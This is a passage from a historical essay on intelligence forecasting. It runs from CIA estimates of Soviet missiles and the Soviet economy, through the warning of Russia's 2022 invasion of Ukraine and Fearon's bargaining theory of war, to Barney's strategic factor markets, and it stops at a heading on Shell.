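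### The missiles in Cuba

American officials quickly used the corrected missile count. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. The speech exposed Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles as a bluff. Many historians think this was one reason he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba the following year, since from there they could reach the United States. If so, an accurate American estimate helped cause the Cuban missile crisis.

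On 19 September 1962 the CIA's Board of National Estimates judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the first missiles had reached the island a few days earlier. The board saw the military advantage of placing them there, but thought the Soviet leaders too cautious to take a step so "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

When anti-aircraft missiles began to appear in Cuba in August 1962, John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected they were there to protect something more important. Other officials were afraid of losing a plane and had kept the U-2 away from western Cuba for weeks. McCone insisted on a flight, and on 14 October a U-2 took 928 photographs that revealed ballistic missile sites.

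McDonald calls the September judgement probably the board's worst failure of the Cold War. The board's reasoning was defensible, since Khrushchev did misjudge the American response and had to take the missiles home. But the board gave no probability. If it had put the chance of a deployment at 15%, readers could have seen that this was still far too high to ignore, because the drawbacks of a flight were small compared with the danger of discovering the missiles only when they were ready to fire.

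The photographs gave Kennedy six days to consider his options in private before he announced a naval blockade. But American analysts still thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were more than 40,000, and they did not know that these troops had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to invade, and his caution protected the United States from a danger that nobody in Washington had forecast.

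### How much the Soviet economy could bear

The CIA could count Soviet missiles in photographs, but it could not measure the Soviet economy that way. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, traces the agency's economic work to 1951, when it wanted to know what forces a potential enemy could afford. At first the analysts overrated the Soviet economy. In 1959 Allen Dulles, then the CIA's director, told Congress that if Soviet industry kept growing at 8% or 9% a year, the gap between the Soviet and American economies would be dangerously narrow by 1970. In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5% in each of the previous two years. Bad harvests explained much of this drop, but the fast growth of the 1950s never returned.

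The historian Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, shows that by the late 1960s American economists had worked out why. Abram Bergson of Harvard had once thought that Soviet planners could keep growth high simply by ordering more investment. He then saw that they would have to devote an ever larger share of national income to it. If that share stays constant, the stock of factories and machines eventually grows no faster than output. Lasting growth then depends on the workforce and on total factor productivity:

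growth of output = growth of workforce + (growth of productivity ÷ labour's share of income)

A CIA study of 1967 found that Soviet productivity had grown by 2.8% a year in the late 1950s but by only 0.6% a year in the early 1960s. If the workforce grows by 1.5% a year and labour's share of income is two thirds, the first rate would sustain output growth of 5.7% a year and the second only 2.4%. The CIA later found that productivity was falling by the early 1970s.

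In July 1977 the CIA predicted that Soviet growth would slow to between 2% and 3.5% a year in the 1980s. It later estimated that growth in the first half of the decade had been 1.8% a year. The 1977 forecast was slightly too high, but it was good, and much better than the 1959 one. Dulles had extended a recent trend, whereas the 1977 analysts understood what was causing the slowdown and knew that the causes would be hard to remove.

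After the Soviet collapse, many Americans believed that the CIA had missed the weakness of the Soviet economy. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had written in 1990 that the agency kept reporting that the economy was soaring. The strongest support for this view came from Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA from 1977 to 1981 and wrote in 1991 that neither he nor his analysts had concluded that "eventually something had to give". But in 1979 Turner had told Congress that low growth "could squeeze their resources to the point where something has to give".

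Andrew Marshall, a Pentagon strategist, and Abram Shulsky, a former Senate and Defense Department official, agree with Turner's 1991 view. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (Long 2018) presents their case alongside Trachtenberg's. Marshall and Shulsky accept that the CIA had noticed the Soviet economic slowdown by the 1960s, but argue that its numbers "did not convey any sense of crisis". The analysts depended on Soviet statistics, which factory managers had reason to inflate. For example, when planners measured a glassworks by the area of glass it produced, its managers made the glass thinner. Analysts who adjusted the figures downward had no solid basis for deciding by how much.

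Trachtenberg sides with Turner's 1979 position. He thinks the economists gave policymakers a "hazy and uncertain" but valuable view of the future, and he finds no basis for Moynihan's charge. Moynihan had predicted in 1979 that the Soviet Union might blow up, but the economic data he used were much like the CIA's. He had also expected a declining Soviet Union to become more aggressive and perhaps seize the Persian Gulf oilfields. According to a CIA study, the agency's annual economic reports to Congress had always been open to the public. Berkowitz and Richelson, in *The CIA Vindicated*, published in The National Interest, likewise conclude that the agencies knew the Soviet system itself was causing the trouble.

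The CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy. It put Soviet output at about 58% of American output in 1975, while the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that the ratio peaked at about 45% around the same year. The overestimate of nearly 30% was serious, but far smaller than the factor of three that Moynihan alleged. At least one of the agency's economists noticed the problem early. In 1967 Gertrude Schroeder went around Moscow to see how Soviet shoppers lived, and concluded that the CIA's comparisons made the Soviet Union look better off than it was.

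Marshall and Shulsky are more convincing about the defence burden, the share of national output that goes to the military. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet burden from 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because it had learned that Soviet factories needed far more resources to make each weapon, not because it had found twice as many weapons. The new figure was therefore evidence of Soviet weakness, though many Americans took it as proof of greater Soviet effort.

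The share of output a rival spends on its military affects how long it can sustain an arms race. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year and its military spending by 4%. If the military takes 7% of output, the increase in its spending uses up about a seventh of the year's growth. If it takes 12%, the increase uses up almost a quarter, and if it takes 25%, half. Anyone who believed the old CIA figure had reason to think Moscow could afford the arms race for decades.

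Nobody has settled how much of Soviet output went to the military. In 1986 the CIA put the share at 16% to 18% for the late 1970s and early 1980s, after adding costs such as aid to allied governments. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, privately suspected it was between 25% and 40%. The Russian historian Irina Bystrova later estimated that the military-industrial complex accounted for about 25% of output in the 1980s and absorbed 75% of research and development.

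Turner could make both his statements because "something has to give" is almost impossible to score. It has no date or probability, and it doesn't say what would give. Soviet leaders might have cut the army, let living standards fall, borrowed abroad or copied China's reforms. But even a vague forecast can be useful. In June 1977 an adviser told President Carter that economic trouble might, for the first time, restrain Soviet foreign policy. Carter wrote in the margin that this "may be most important of all". In 1982 Reagan's national security adviser used a CIA report to argue that denying Moscow Western credit, food and technology would put pressure on its military budget.

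Reagan's government acted on part of this advice. In 1981 France shared documents from an agent inside the KGB, which showed how much Western technology the Soviets were acquiring. The United States and its allies then expelled Soviet officers, tightened export controls and, allegedly, fed the KGB faulty designs. Long thinks these measures almost certainly helped end the Cold War by raising Moscow's costs, but that nobody can know how much sooner it ended as a result.

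Soviet leaders knew about their economic problems too. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin listed most of them in a speech in 1965, and Yuri Andropov trusted the CIA's figures more than those of his own government. They agreed with the American assessment, but feared that truly fixing the problems would end the Communist Party's control of the economy.

When Mikhail Gorbachev finally tried such a cure, American analysts were slow to believe it. National Intelligence Estimates in 1987 and 1988 still doubted that Soviet military policy would change fundamentally. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. McDonald considers the analysts' scepticism the most important fault in the estimates of those years. It seems to have done little harm, because Reagan had met Gorbachev several times and relied on his own impression,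 as Marrin would expect of a president. The two men had signed a treaty abolishing their countries' medium-range missiles a year before the announcement.

### Making a rival spend

Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, also influenced how the Pentagon thought about the rivalry. A net assessment compares two rivals' strengths, weaknesses and trends to find where one can gain on the other. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), a review written for the Pentagon, traces the idea to a report Marshall published in 1972 at RAND, a research institute that works for the US military. Marshall saw the contest with Moscow as practically endless and thought that both sides would always be short of money. He argued that the Pentagon should decide what strategy would serve it best in each part of the competition before buying weapons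 for it, and should try to reach its goals at less cost than the Soviets reached theirs.

A plan of this kind is called a competitive strategy. The planner looks for a lasting Soviet weakness that matches a lasting American strength, then works through at least three moves: an American action, the likely Soviet response, and the next American action. The plan starts about five years ahead and covers fifteen or twenty years. It succeeds if it leaves the United States better off, for example because the Soviets have spent money on defences that could have gone to attacking forces.

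Andrew May, then the office's associate director, explained how to find such openings in an interview, *The Art of Tailoring Competitive Strategies* (Manea, 2014). He advised looking for things the rival already does that make little sense, such as odd spending patterns, and working out what in its history or politics explains them. If the cause is likely to last, one can encourage the behavior. He thought this was more reliable than trying to create a new fear.

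Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, cited American bombers as a past success. The Soviet Union had good reason to fear bombers. It had the longest borders in the world, which a bomber could cross almost anywhere, and its leaders remembered the German air attacks of June 1941. By about 1980 it had more than 2,000 fighters and roughly 10,000 missile launchers to defend its own territory. On this argument, the United States kept and improved its bombers and so made Moscow spend money on air defence that it could have spent on, for example, the navy.

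### Did Soviet spending respond?

The Soviet Union spent heavily on air defence, but it is hard to know how much of that spending was a response to American choices. Suppose Moscow spent 35 billion roubles and would have spent 20 billion if the Americans had scrapped their bombers. The bombers then added 15 billion roubles to Soviet spending, not 35 billion. Moscow would have wanted some air defence anyway, against other NATO countries and China, and its air force commanders would have fought to keep their budget.

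The United States also spent heavily on its side of the exchange, including about 45 billion dollars eventually for 21 B-2 stealth bombers. The Air Force wanted bombers anyway, so not all of this was a cost of the strategy, but it is also hard to credit the strategy with the bombers' effects. Marshall recalled that the officials behind the earlier examples of imposing costs had done "little detailed analysis", because the benefits had seemed almost self-evident. They therefore left no forecasts that historians could compare with what the Soviets did.

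Reagan's arms build-up is a better test because it was large and fairly sudden. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American governments warned that Soviet military spending was growing by 4% or 5% a year. CIA analysts found in 1982 that it had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had not grown at all. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later pointed out that the CIA's revised figures showed Soviet military spending staying roughly constant through the 1980s. If that is right, Moscow did not try to match Reagan's build-up. These estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest response, but they should have shown a ruinous arms race if there had been one.

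The Strategic Defense Initiative is the best-known supposed trap for the Soviet Union. Reagan proposed in March 1983 to develop defences, partly in space, that could shoot down nuclear missiles. The arms control researcher Pavel Podvig used official Soviet documents from the period to test whether the Soviet Union bankrupted itself trying to keep up, as Reagan's admirers often say. The Soviet leadership approved large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons in 1985, but these included many projects that weapons designers already wanted. Soviet experts soon concluded that they could avoid a technological race by improving their missiles and developing weapons to attack satellites. Podvig found that the initiative made arms control negotiations harder but did not decide their outcome.

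Moscow had responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative with cheaper countermeasures, as a careful planner would have feared. The initiative still worried Gorbachev, who spent much of his 1986 Reykjavik summit with Reagan trying to limit it to laboratory research. It may have strengthened his belief that the Soviet Union was falling behind in technology, but that is different from forcing him to spend more.

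More military spending also might not have weakened the Soviet economy much. The CIA estimated at the time that the military took about 15% of output during the Korean War and about 9% in the 1960s, so growth slowed after the burden had fallen. The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer judged that higher military spending contributed little to the slowdown of the 1980s. However, the military took many of the best engineers, and its share of output may not reflect what civilian industry lost without them.

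### Explaining the end of the Cold War

In their biography *The Last Warrior*, Marshall's former colleagues Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts suggest that his pursuit of an accurate figure for the Soviet defence burden may have been his most important contribution to American strategy in the Cold War's last decade. A country that knows its rival is struggling can compete with more confidence and choose the areas where competition hurts the rival most.

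The political scientist Michael Desch criticizes Marshall's record in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014). He points out that in the late 1950s Marshall had access to secret intelligence that should have shown him the missile gap was a myth, yet he worked for Kennedy's campaign. In 1976 Marshall contributed to Team B, a group of outside critics who read the CIA's secret material and reached a much more alarming view of Soviet power than the agency's analysts. Desch also says Marshall wrongly believed that the Soviets used their resources more efficiently than the Americans did. He asks why Marshall thought the United States had to compete so urgently if he really knew that the Soviet economy was in deep trouble.

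One of Desch's objections is that the strategy of imposing costs conflicts with Marshall's early work. Marshall argued that habits and rivalries inside the Soviet system drove its weapons programmes much more than American actions did, but the strategy works only if the Soviets react to those actions. May's advice to encourage a rival's existing habits partly answers this, since an organisation devoted to air defence may use any new bomber to justify asking for more money. But a planner who relies on such habits must accept that much of the spending would have happened anyway.

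Desch is an openly hostile reviewer, and some of his evidence is weak. For example, most defence secretaries' memoirs don't mention Marshall, but that is weak evidence that he lacked influence, because he worked in secret. The secrecy also makes it hard for Marshall's admirers to prove their case. By 2014 his office had produced roughly 25 net assessments and the government had declassified only one, so outsiders cannot check how often he was right or whether anyone changed a decision because of him.

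The timing also counts against the strongest claims. Weinberger made competitive strategies a formal programme in February 1986, almost a year after Gorbachev came to power. According to Andre, the programme had practically stopped working by January 1989. Older decisions about bombers and submarines followed a similar logic, but officials made them without Marshall's method. May himself thinks the Soviet Union's economic system was going to doom it eventually, though better management might have made it last longer. He credits the strategy mainly with persuading pessimistic Americans in the 1970s that they were the stronger side.

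The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth also explain the Soviet retreat mainly by economic decline. In their account, Soviet performance worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. Soviet leaders took several years to recognise that the trend was lasting, and by the early 1980s they were looking for ways to reduce their commitments abroad. They see Gorbachev's retreat from Eastern Europe as a reasonable response to a loss of relative power. If they are right, American foresight mattered very little, because the decline would have happened whether or not anyone in Washington had predicted it.

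Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, objected that although Soviet leaders were already worried about their relative power in 1980, neither Brezhnev nor Andropov would ever have done what Gorbachev did. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that the older leaders had already begun to retreat by limiting the growth of military spending and ruling out an invasion of Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule.

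In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg (2014) thinks the records on Poland support Brooks and Wohlforth. On 10 December 1981 Andropov told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that Soviet troops would not go in even if Solidarity took control of the country, because he feared Western economic sanctions. Nobody at the meeting contradicted him. The Polish government imposed martial law three days later, so his position was never tested, and he might have changed his mind, as leaders sometimes do when they see a loss coming. Kramer himself regarded the remark as an anomaly, but it is still striking that the head of the KGB was willing to make it.

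Economic decline therefore seems to explain why Soviet leaders had to change course better than it explains the course they chose. Other poor dictatorships have kept their armies and let their people go hungry. Gorbachev became leader partly because Brezhnev, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko died within 28 months. He made a great difference, as the research on leaders' deaths would suggest for a country where one party held all the power. In the 1970s, American analysts could not have forecast his choices, and there is little sign that American strategists caused them.

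American advice probably had its clearest effect through controls on technology, which raised Soviet costs in an area where Moscow relied on the West. The United States also avoided some mistakes because it knew the Soviet Union was weaker than it looked, but it still overspent. The CIA later found that its estimates from 1974 to 1986 had all exaggerated the Soviet Union's plans to modernise its forces.

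### Arms control and warning

Herman and McDonald both conclude that Western intelligence contributed most by making the rivalry safer. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers on each side. Moscow refused to admit inspectors, so each government had to check the other from a distance. The negotiators therefore limited underground silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could photograph, and left out missile production, which satellites could not see. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

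Herman thinks arms control would never have started without this ability to check. That is convincing, since Congress would hardly have accepted an agreement that depended on trusting Moscow. McDonald goes further and says that satellite intelligence stabilised and "eventually ended" the arms race, which gives it too much credit. SALT I did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted more of them to each missile, and both had more than twice as many strategic warheads by the late 1980s as in 1972. Satellites made a bargain possible only when both governments already wanted one.

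The other contribution was warning of an attack. Western countries watched Soviet forces day and night for unusual activity. Herman admits that their record was unimpressive when the Soviets moved against other countries. They failed to warn of the interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and did not foresee the scale of the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. They did better with Poland in 1980 and 1981, when American diplomats used intelligence about Soviet preparations to signal that Washington was watching. Herman thinks this may have helped to deter an invasion, although Andropov's fear of sanctions was another reason for restraint.

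Since the Soviet Union never attacked the West, nobody knows whether the system would have given warning in time. Herman thinks the belief in it mattered more, because presidents who expected warning did not have to live in fear of another Pearl Harbor. A false alarm in November 1979 supports him. A training tape made American computers show a massive Soviet missile attack, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. Without those sources, they would have had much less reason to stay calm.

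Intelligence about Soviet fears also had some effect. In early 1984 British analysts concluded, partly from Gordievsky's reports, that Moscow had been seriously afraid of an American first strike. Herman credits this assessment, whether or not it was correct, with influencing Reagan's turn to a more moderate tone that year.

Herman and McDonald both spent their careers in or around intelligence, so they may be inclined to think it mattered, but they do not claim that intelligence gave the West a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union also had satellites and could count American launchers in the same way. Without that ability, it would have had little reason to sign the treaties.

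## The warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022, tested whether Western intelligence could warn of a major attack in Europe, something the Cold War had never tested. American and British officials foresaw the invasion about four months ahead and told their allies, the Ukrainian government, the public and Vladimir Putin. They also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, but it never fell. Putin based his whole plan on a forecast of a short war, which was also wrong.

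### What Washington and London saw

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and had backed separatists in eastern Ukraine's Donbas region ever since. In March 2021 it began to mass troops near the border. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ukraine's partners dismissed the danger that spring because the troops lacked the support units needed for an invasion and Russian media were not preparing the public for war. The partners were right, and the build-up turned out to be an exercise. But the Kremlin watched their reaction and concluded that it could bring up the missing units faster than they could send weapons. The study is presented as testimony, and two of its four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions.

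By the autumn the evidence was much more alarming. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes a briefing that President Biden's advisers gave him in mid-October. They had satellite pictures, intercepted communications, and reports from human sources, and could see Russian troops stockpiling munitions and food. They expected a winter attack from several directions. Two forces from the north would take Kyiv in a few days, while Russian military intelligence killed President Volodymyr Zelensky and installed a friendly government. Orders that the Ukrainians later captured describe much the same plan.

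Some of this knowledge probably came through Ukraine. After 2014 the CIA trained officers of Ukraine's military intelligence and built 12 secret bases near the Russian border, from which they intercepted Russian communications.

Nobody in Washington could be sure what Putin would decide. In early November Biden sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow to tell Putin that the Americans knew about his preparations and would punish him for an invasion. Burns came home believing that Putin had already made up his mind. But Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in December that Putin had not, and Biden did not say he was convinced until 18 February. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) notes that American officials had thought an attack likely on 20 January, and that Biden then told allies it could come on 16 February.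 Critics accused the Americans of crying wolf, according to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*.

The two governments published an unusual amount of their intelligence. In early December the White House let *The Washington Post* report that Russia might attack with as many as 175,000 troops. In January and February, American officials announced that Russian operatives were ready to stage a fake attack in eastern Ukraine, that Russia was recruiting Ukrainian politicians for a puppet government, and that it planned to film a fake massacre with actors playing mourners. They shared some details only in private. On 12 January Burns told Zelensky that the Russians meant to seize Hostomel airport, northwest of Kyiv, and fly in troops.

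Most of this account comes from interviews with officials whose forecast turned out to be right, so it may overstate how certain they were at the time.

### Why allies and Kyiv doubted it

At the end of October 2021 Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. Two weeks later Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors. Those from Britain, Canada and the Baltic states agreed with her, but several others were sceptical and remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons before the war of 2003. They asked for more proof, but the Americans held back much of the raw intelligence to protect their sources.

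French military intelligence could see the Russian troops, but thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Putin had other options. They were right about the cost. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead. Their mistake was to assume that Putin expected the same. To forecast his decision, they had to know what he believed, even if he was wrong. The Americans had better evidence of his plans. They also wrongly expected Russia to win quickly, which may have helped them predict the invasion by making it seem more sensible to them than it did to the French.

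The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, reportedly told Burns just before the invasion that it would not happen. Kahl was in Kyiv for talks when it began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

Zelensky also thought Putin was bluffing. He played the warnings down partly because talk of war was hurting the economy, at an estimated cost of more than 15 billion dollars, and because he feared that people would flee. He later said that the Russians would have devoured a country in chaos, but nobody can check this forecast of what a public alarm would have caused. His officials disagreed with one another. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, publicly predicted in November that Russia would attack in January or February. The commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster but met what he called political barriers.

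Even the Ukrainians who expected an attack mostly thought it would come in the Donbas, and took the Russian forces north of Kyiv for a diversion. When the invasion began, Russian troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1. Burns had named Hostomel airport as a target six weeks earlier, but the Russian landing there still achieved tactical surprise. Ukraine had also waited until January to unify its Territorial Defence Forces, which were meant to organise reservists and volunteers into units. As a result, these forces went to war without heavy weapons and with few working chains of command.

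### The forecast that Kyiv would fall

Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalls being told that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. American officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this was a bad assessment.

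Gustafson and colleagues point out that analysts can count an army's tanks but can't observe how well it will fight until it does. The Afghan army had collapsed in August 2021 much faster than Washington expected, and analysts may have overcorrected. American agencies also seem to have known more about Russia than about Ukraine.

The forecast that Kyiv would fall was plausible. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the Russian plan could have worked if Russian forces had carried it out competently, and that it came closer to success than most people realise. An analyst who gave Kyiv a 60% chance of falling may have been well calibrated, but a 95% forecast would be much harder to defend. Officials mostly said that Kyiv "could" fall, without giving a probability, so nobody can score their forecasts.

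Ukraine probably received fewer weapons because of this error, since a government has little reason to send a year's supply of shells to an ally whose army it expects to last a week. Critics have said that arms could have arrived sooner and in larger quantities. Ukraine's artillery kept up with Russia's for about six weeks and then ran short of ammunition, and by June the Russians were firing ten times as much. NATO countries might have started ordering shells in the autumn of 2021 if they had expected a long war, though apart from the United States they had small stocks and little industrial capacity to replace them.

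### Moscow's forecast of a short war

Russia planned to defeat Ukraine in ten days and annex it by August 2022. The FSB, Russia's security service, had commissioned or collected extensive surveys in which Ukrainians appeared politically apathetic and distrustful of their leaders. The surveys may have been accurate, but they measured opinion before an invasion, and the plan depended on how an invasion would change it.

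Moscow had agents inside Ukraine's government and security service. But the problem, as in 1941, was what people dared to tell the leader and what he was willing to hear. A very small group drew up the plan under Putin's direction. Some deputy heads of branches in the Russian general staff learned of the invasion only days before it began, and combat units only hours before. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong, and the plan had no fallback.

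Secrecy helped Russia surprise the defenders north of Kyiv, but it also left Russian troops unprepared. They had supplies for about four days, and some had packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. In March 2022 an American official said Putin's senior advisers were "afraid to tell him the truth" (Fortune, 2022). A rival government has obvious reasons to say this, but Putin also reportedly dismissed more than 150 intelligence officers that spring, some for overly optimistic reports about Ukraine.

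Russia suffered heavily for this mistake. Its forces failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences, lost many of their best paratroopers at Hostomel, and left the Kyiv region after about five weeks. By December 2023, American intelligence estimated that Russia had lost two thirds of its pre-invasion tanks and a number of soldiers equal to 87% of its pre-war active ground force.

### What the warning changed

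The warning did not deter the attack. Its clearest political effect was that the allies prepared for an invasion many of them did not expect. After about a month of briefings in late 2021, the doubters agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right. Within a week of the invasion, Western governments had cut several large Russian banks off from the main international payment-messaging network and frozen about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves. In 2014 they had taken four months to agree on serious sanctions, and did so only after a missile from separatist territory destroyed an airliner. The warning probably helped governments act faster in 2022, but that attack was also far larger and harder to excuse, and Ukraine's resistance made it easier to argue for helping.

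The intelligence strengthened the case in London for sending Ukraine light anti-tank missiles, which began to arrive in January. Many people credit such missiles with saving Kyiv, but Zabrodskyi and colleagues give more credit to the massed fire of two Ukrainian artillery brigades. If they are right, the missiles were useful but did not decide the battle.

Ukraine's aircraft and air defences benefited more directly from the warning. Russian forces attacked about 75% of fixed defence sites in the first 48 hours, but the Ukrainians had already moved many of their aircraft, air-defence launchers and ammunition stores. They began about a week before the invasion and sped up in the last three days. On 22 February American officials told the foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, which Russian units would attack, where and in what order. But Ukrainian forces had practised dispersal for years and had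 intelligence of their own, so their success was only partly due to the Americans. Because much of the movement came so late, ground-based air defences were still moving and could not fight for the first three days, according to Wavell Room, a British website on military affairs. The surviving fighter aircraft had to fill the gap.

The disclosures may also have spoiled some of Russia's pretexts. The fake massacre film never appeared, and the publicity may have stopped some staged attacks (NDU Press, 2023). This assumes that Russia needed a pretext, which is doubtful, because it invaded without a convincing one. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, believed that exposing Putin's plans had delayed the invasion. He may be right, but outside observers can't tell whether publicity delayed the invasion or Russia had never planned it for an earlier date.

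Both sides later adapted. Gustafson and colleagues describe how Russia replaced insecure radios, hid its headquarters better and made better use of drones, while many of its agents in Ukraine defected or stopped working for it. By early 2024 neither side had much of an intelligence advantage, and the West gained little from publishing more secrets.

### Whether earlier action could have deterred Putin

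In November 2021, Zelensky's advisers complained that the United States was doing too little to deter Russia, and his defence minister asked Washington for air defences. Zelensky wondered why, if the danger was so urgent, the Americans had not sent more advanced weapons much earlier. Five days before the invasion, he asked why the West was waiting to impose sanctions if it was so sure of war. In *Appeasement*, the historian Plokhy (2025) uses the title word to describe the whole lead-up to the war.

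These critics have a good argument, because the Kremlin's confidence that outsiders would not interfere much was an important reason for the invasion. Putin had seen the West react mildly to his war with Georgia in 2008 and his seizure of Crimea in 2014.

By late 2021, the West had few strong threats left. Biden had ruled out fighting Russia directly. Putin had built up financial reserves and expected Europe's need for Russian gas to weaken any sanctions. American officials argued that sanctions would no longer deter him once they were in force. A rush of weapons might have brought the attack forward, since Burns had left Moscow thinking that Putin saw his chance to control Ukraine slipping away. Large arms deliveries would probably have helped most before July 2021, when the FSB set up a directorate to plan the occupation, but nobody then had a forecast that would have justified them.

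### War as a failed bargain

Putin's mistake fits a well-known theory of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that wars destroy lives and wealth. If two rivals knew how a war would end, both could gain by agreeing on similar terms without fighting. Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

Suppose Russia and Ukraine are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. If both think Russia has a 60% chance of winning, Russia expects 60 − 15 = 45 from a war and Ukraine expects 40 − 15 = 25. Any settlement that gives Russia between 45 and 75 is then better for both. Now suppose Russia puts its chance at 95%, while Ukraine puts Russia's chance at 50%. Russia will accept no less than 80 and Ukraine will give up no more than 65, so they can't agree. With a prize of 100, a settlement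 becomes impossible when:

difference between the two estimates (in percentage points) > Russia's cost + Ukraine's cost

In the second case the difference is 45 and the costs add up to 30.

A forecast could therefore prevent some wars if both sides believed it. If Putin had been convinced in January 2022 that Kyiv would hold and that he would lose hundreds of thousands of men, he might well not have invaded. But the Americans also expected Russia to win quickly, so if Burns had shared their full assessment in Moscow, it would have encouraged the attack.

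Fearon also explains why rivals can't simply tell each other how strong they are. Each side gains by looking stronger than it is, so the other discounts what it hears. Some strengths also disappear once the rival knows about them. If Ukraine had shown Russia where it planned to move its air defences, to prove that they would survive, Russia could have attacked them there.

Fearon's second cause of war is that neither side can trust the other's promises. Suppose both agree that Russia's chance of winning is 60% now and will fall to 40% as Ukraine grows stronger. The least that Russia would accept then falls from 45 to 25. Ukraine can promise to honour a settlement that gives Russia 50, but Russia knows that Ukraine will later have good reason to demand better terms. Russia may therefore fight now, even though the two sides agree on every probability. An accurate forecast can thus make war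 more likely, because the declining side learns from it that its chances will get worse. Ukraine had equally good reason to distrust Russia, which promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, but later took Crimea.

The third cause is a prize that the rivals can't divide. Fearon thinks this is rarely enough to explain a war, since they can usually trade something else. It may matter more here because Putin had written that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and he planned to take over the Ukrainian state, which left little room for a compromise over borders or alliances.

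The war is a rough test of these explanations. If mistaken expectations had been the only obstacle to a settlement, the fighting should have corrected them and produced one, but the war has now lasted nearly five years. In November 2026 American-mediated talks in Abu Dhabi led to an agreement in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners from each side. But the Russian negotiators said they had no mandate even to discuss ending strikes on Ukraine's energy grid, according to *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* (Dixon and Beznosiuk, 2026). In early December officials from Ukraine, Europe and the United States met to agree on a common position before further talks with Russia, according to *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026).

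Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* that Zelensky says he is ready for a ceasefire along the current front line. Russia wants roughly 6,000 square kilometres more, and Zelensky warns that it would lose a million troops taking them. The two governments may still disagree about who would win that fight, and Moscow will discount a figure that Kyiv has good reason to exaggerate. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026) describes a second obstacle, Russia's objection to European security forces in Ukraine. Kyiv wants those forces as a guarantee because it does not trust Russia to keep a ceasefire, and a better forecast of the fighting would not remove that distrust.

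## Companies that tried to see further than their competitors

Rival companies, unlike Russia and Ukraine, can usually settle who gets land, patents, skilled staff or smaller companies by bidding for them. Barney (1986), in *Strategic Factor Markets*, used this to work out when a better forecast makes money. Foss (2006), in *More on Strategic Factor Markets*, restates Barney's argument that a company gains an advantage only if it pays less for some of these things than they will earn. Sellers and other bidders have good reason to prevent that, so a buyer gets a bargain only by foreseeing the value better than they do, or by luck.

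Suppose an oil field is for sale. One company correctly forecasts that it is worth 130, while every other bidder values it at 100. That company can win with a bid just above 100 and earn almost 30. If a rival gets the same forecast, the two bid against each other until the price is close to 130, and the gain goes to the seller.

The first company keeps what it earned before its rivals caught up. If it buys one such field a year and its rivals need three years to match its forecasts, it gains about 90 and nothing after that. Share traders face the same limit, with or without AI. Luck can produce the same profit. A company that valued the field at 100, like everyone else, and happened to win it would also earn 30.

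Barney concluded that studying the market gives a company no edge, because its rivals can study the same market with the same methods. He thought a company would learn more from studying its own skills, which outsiders cannot easily see. A later article on bargaining, also called *Strategic factor markets*, adds an exception. If the oil field is worth 130 to a company with a pipeline next door and 100 to anyone else, that company can profit even when everybody knows both figures.

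### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

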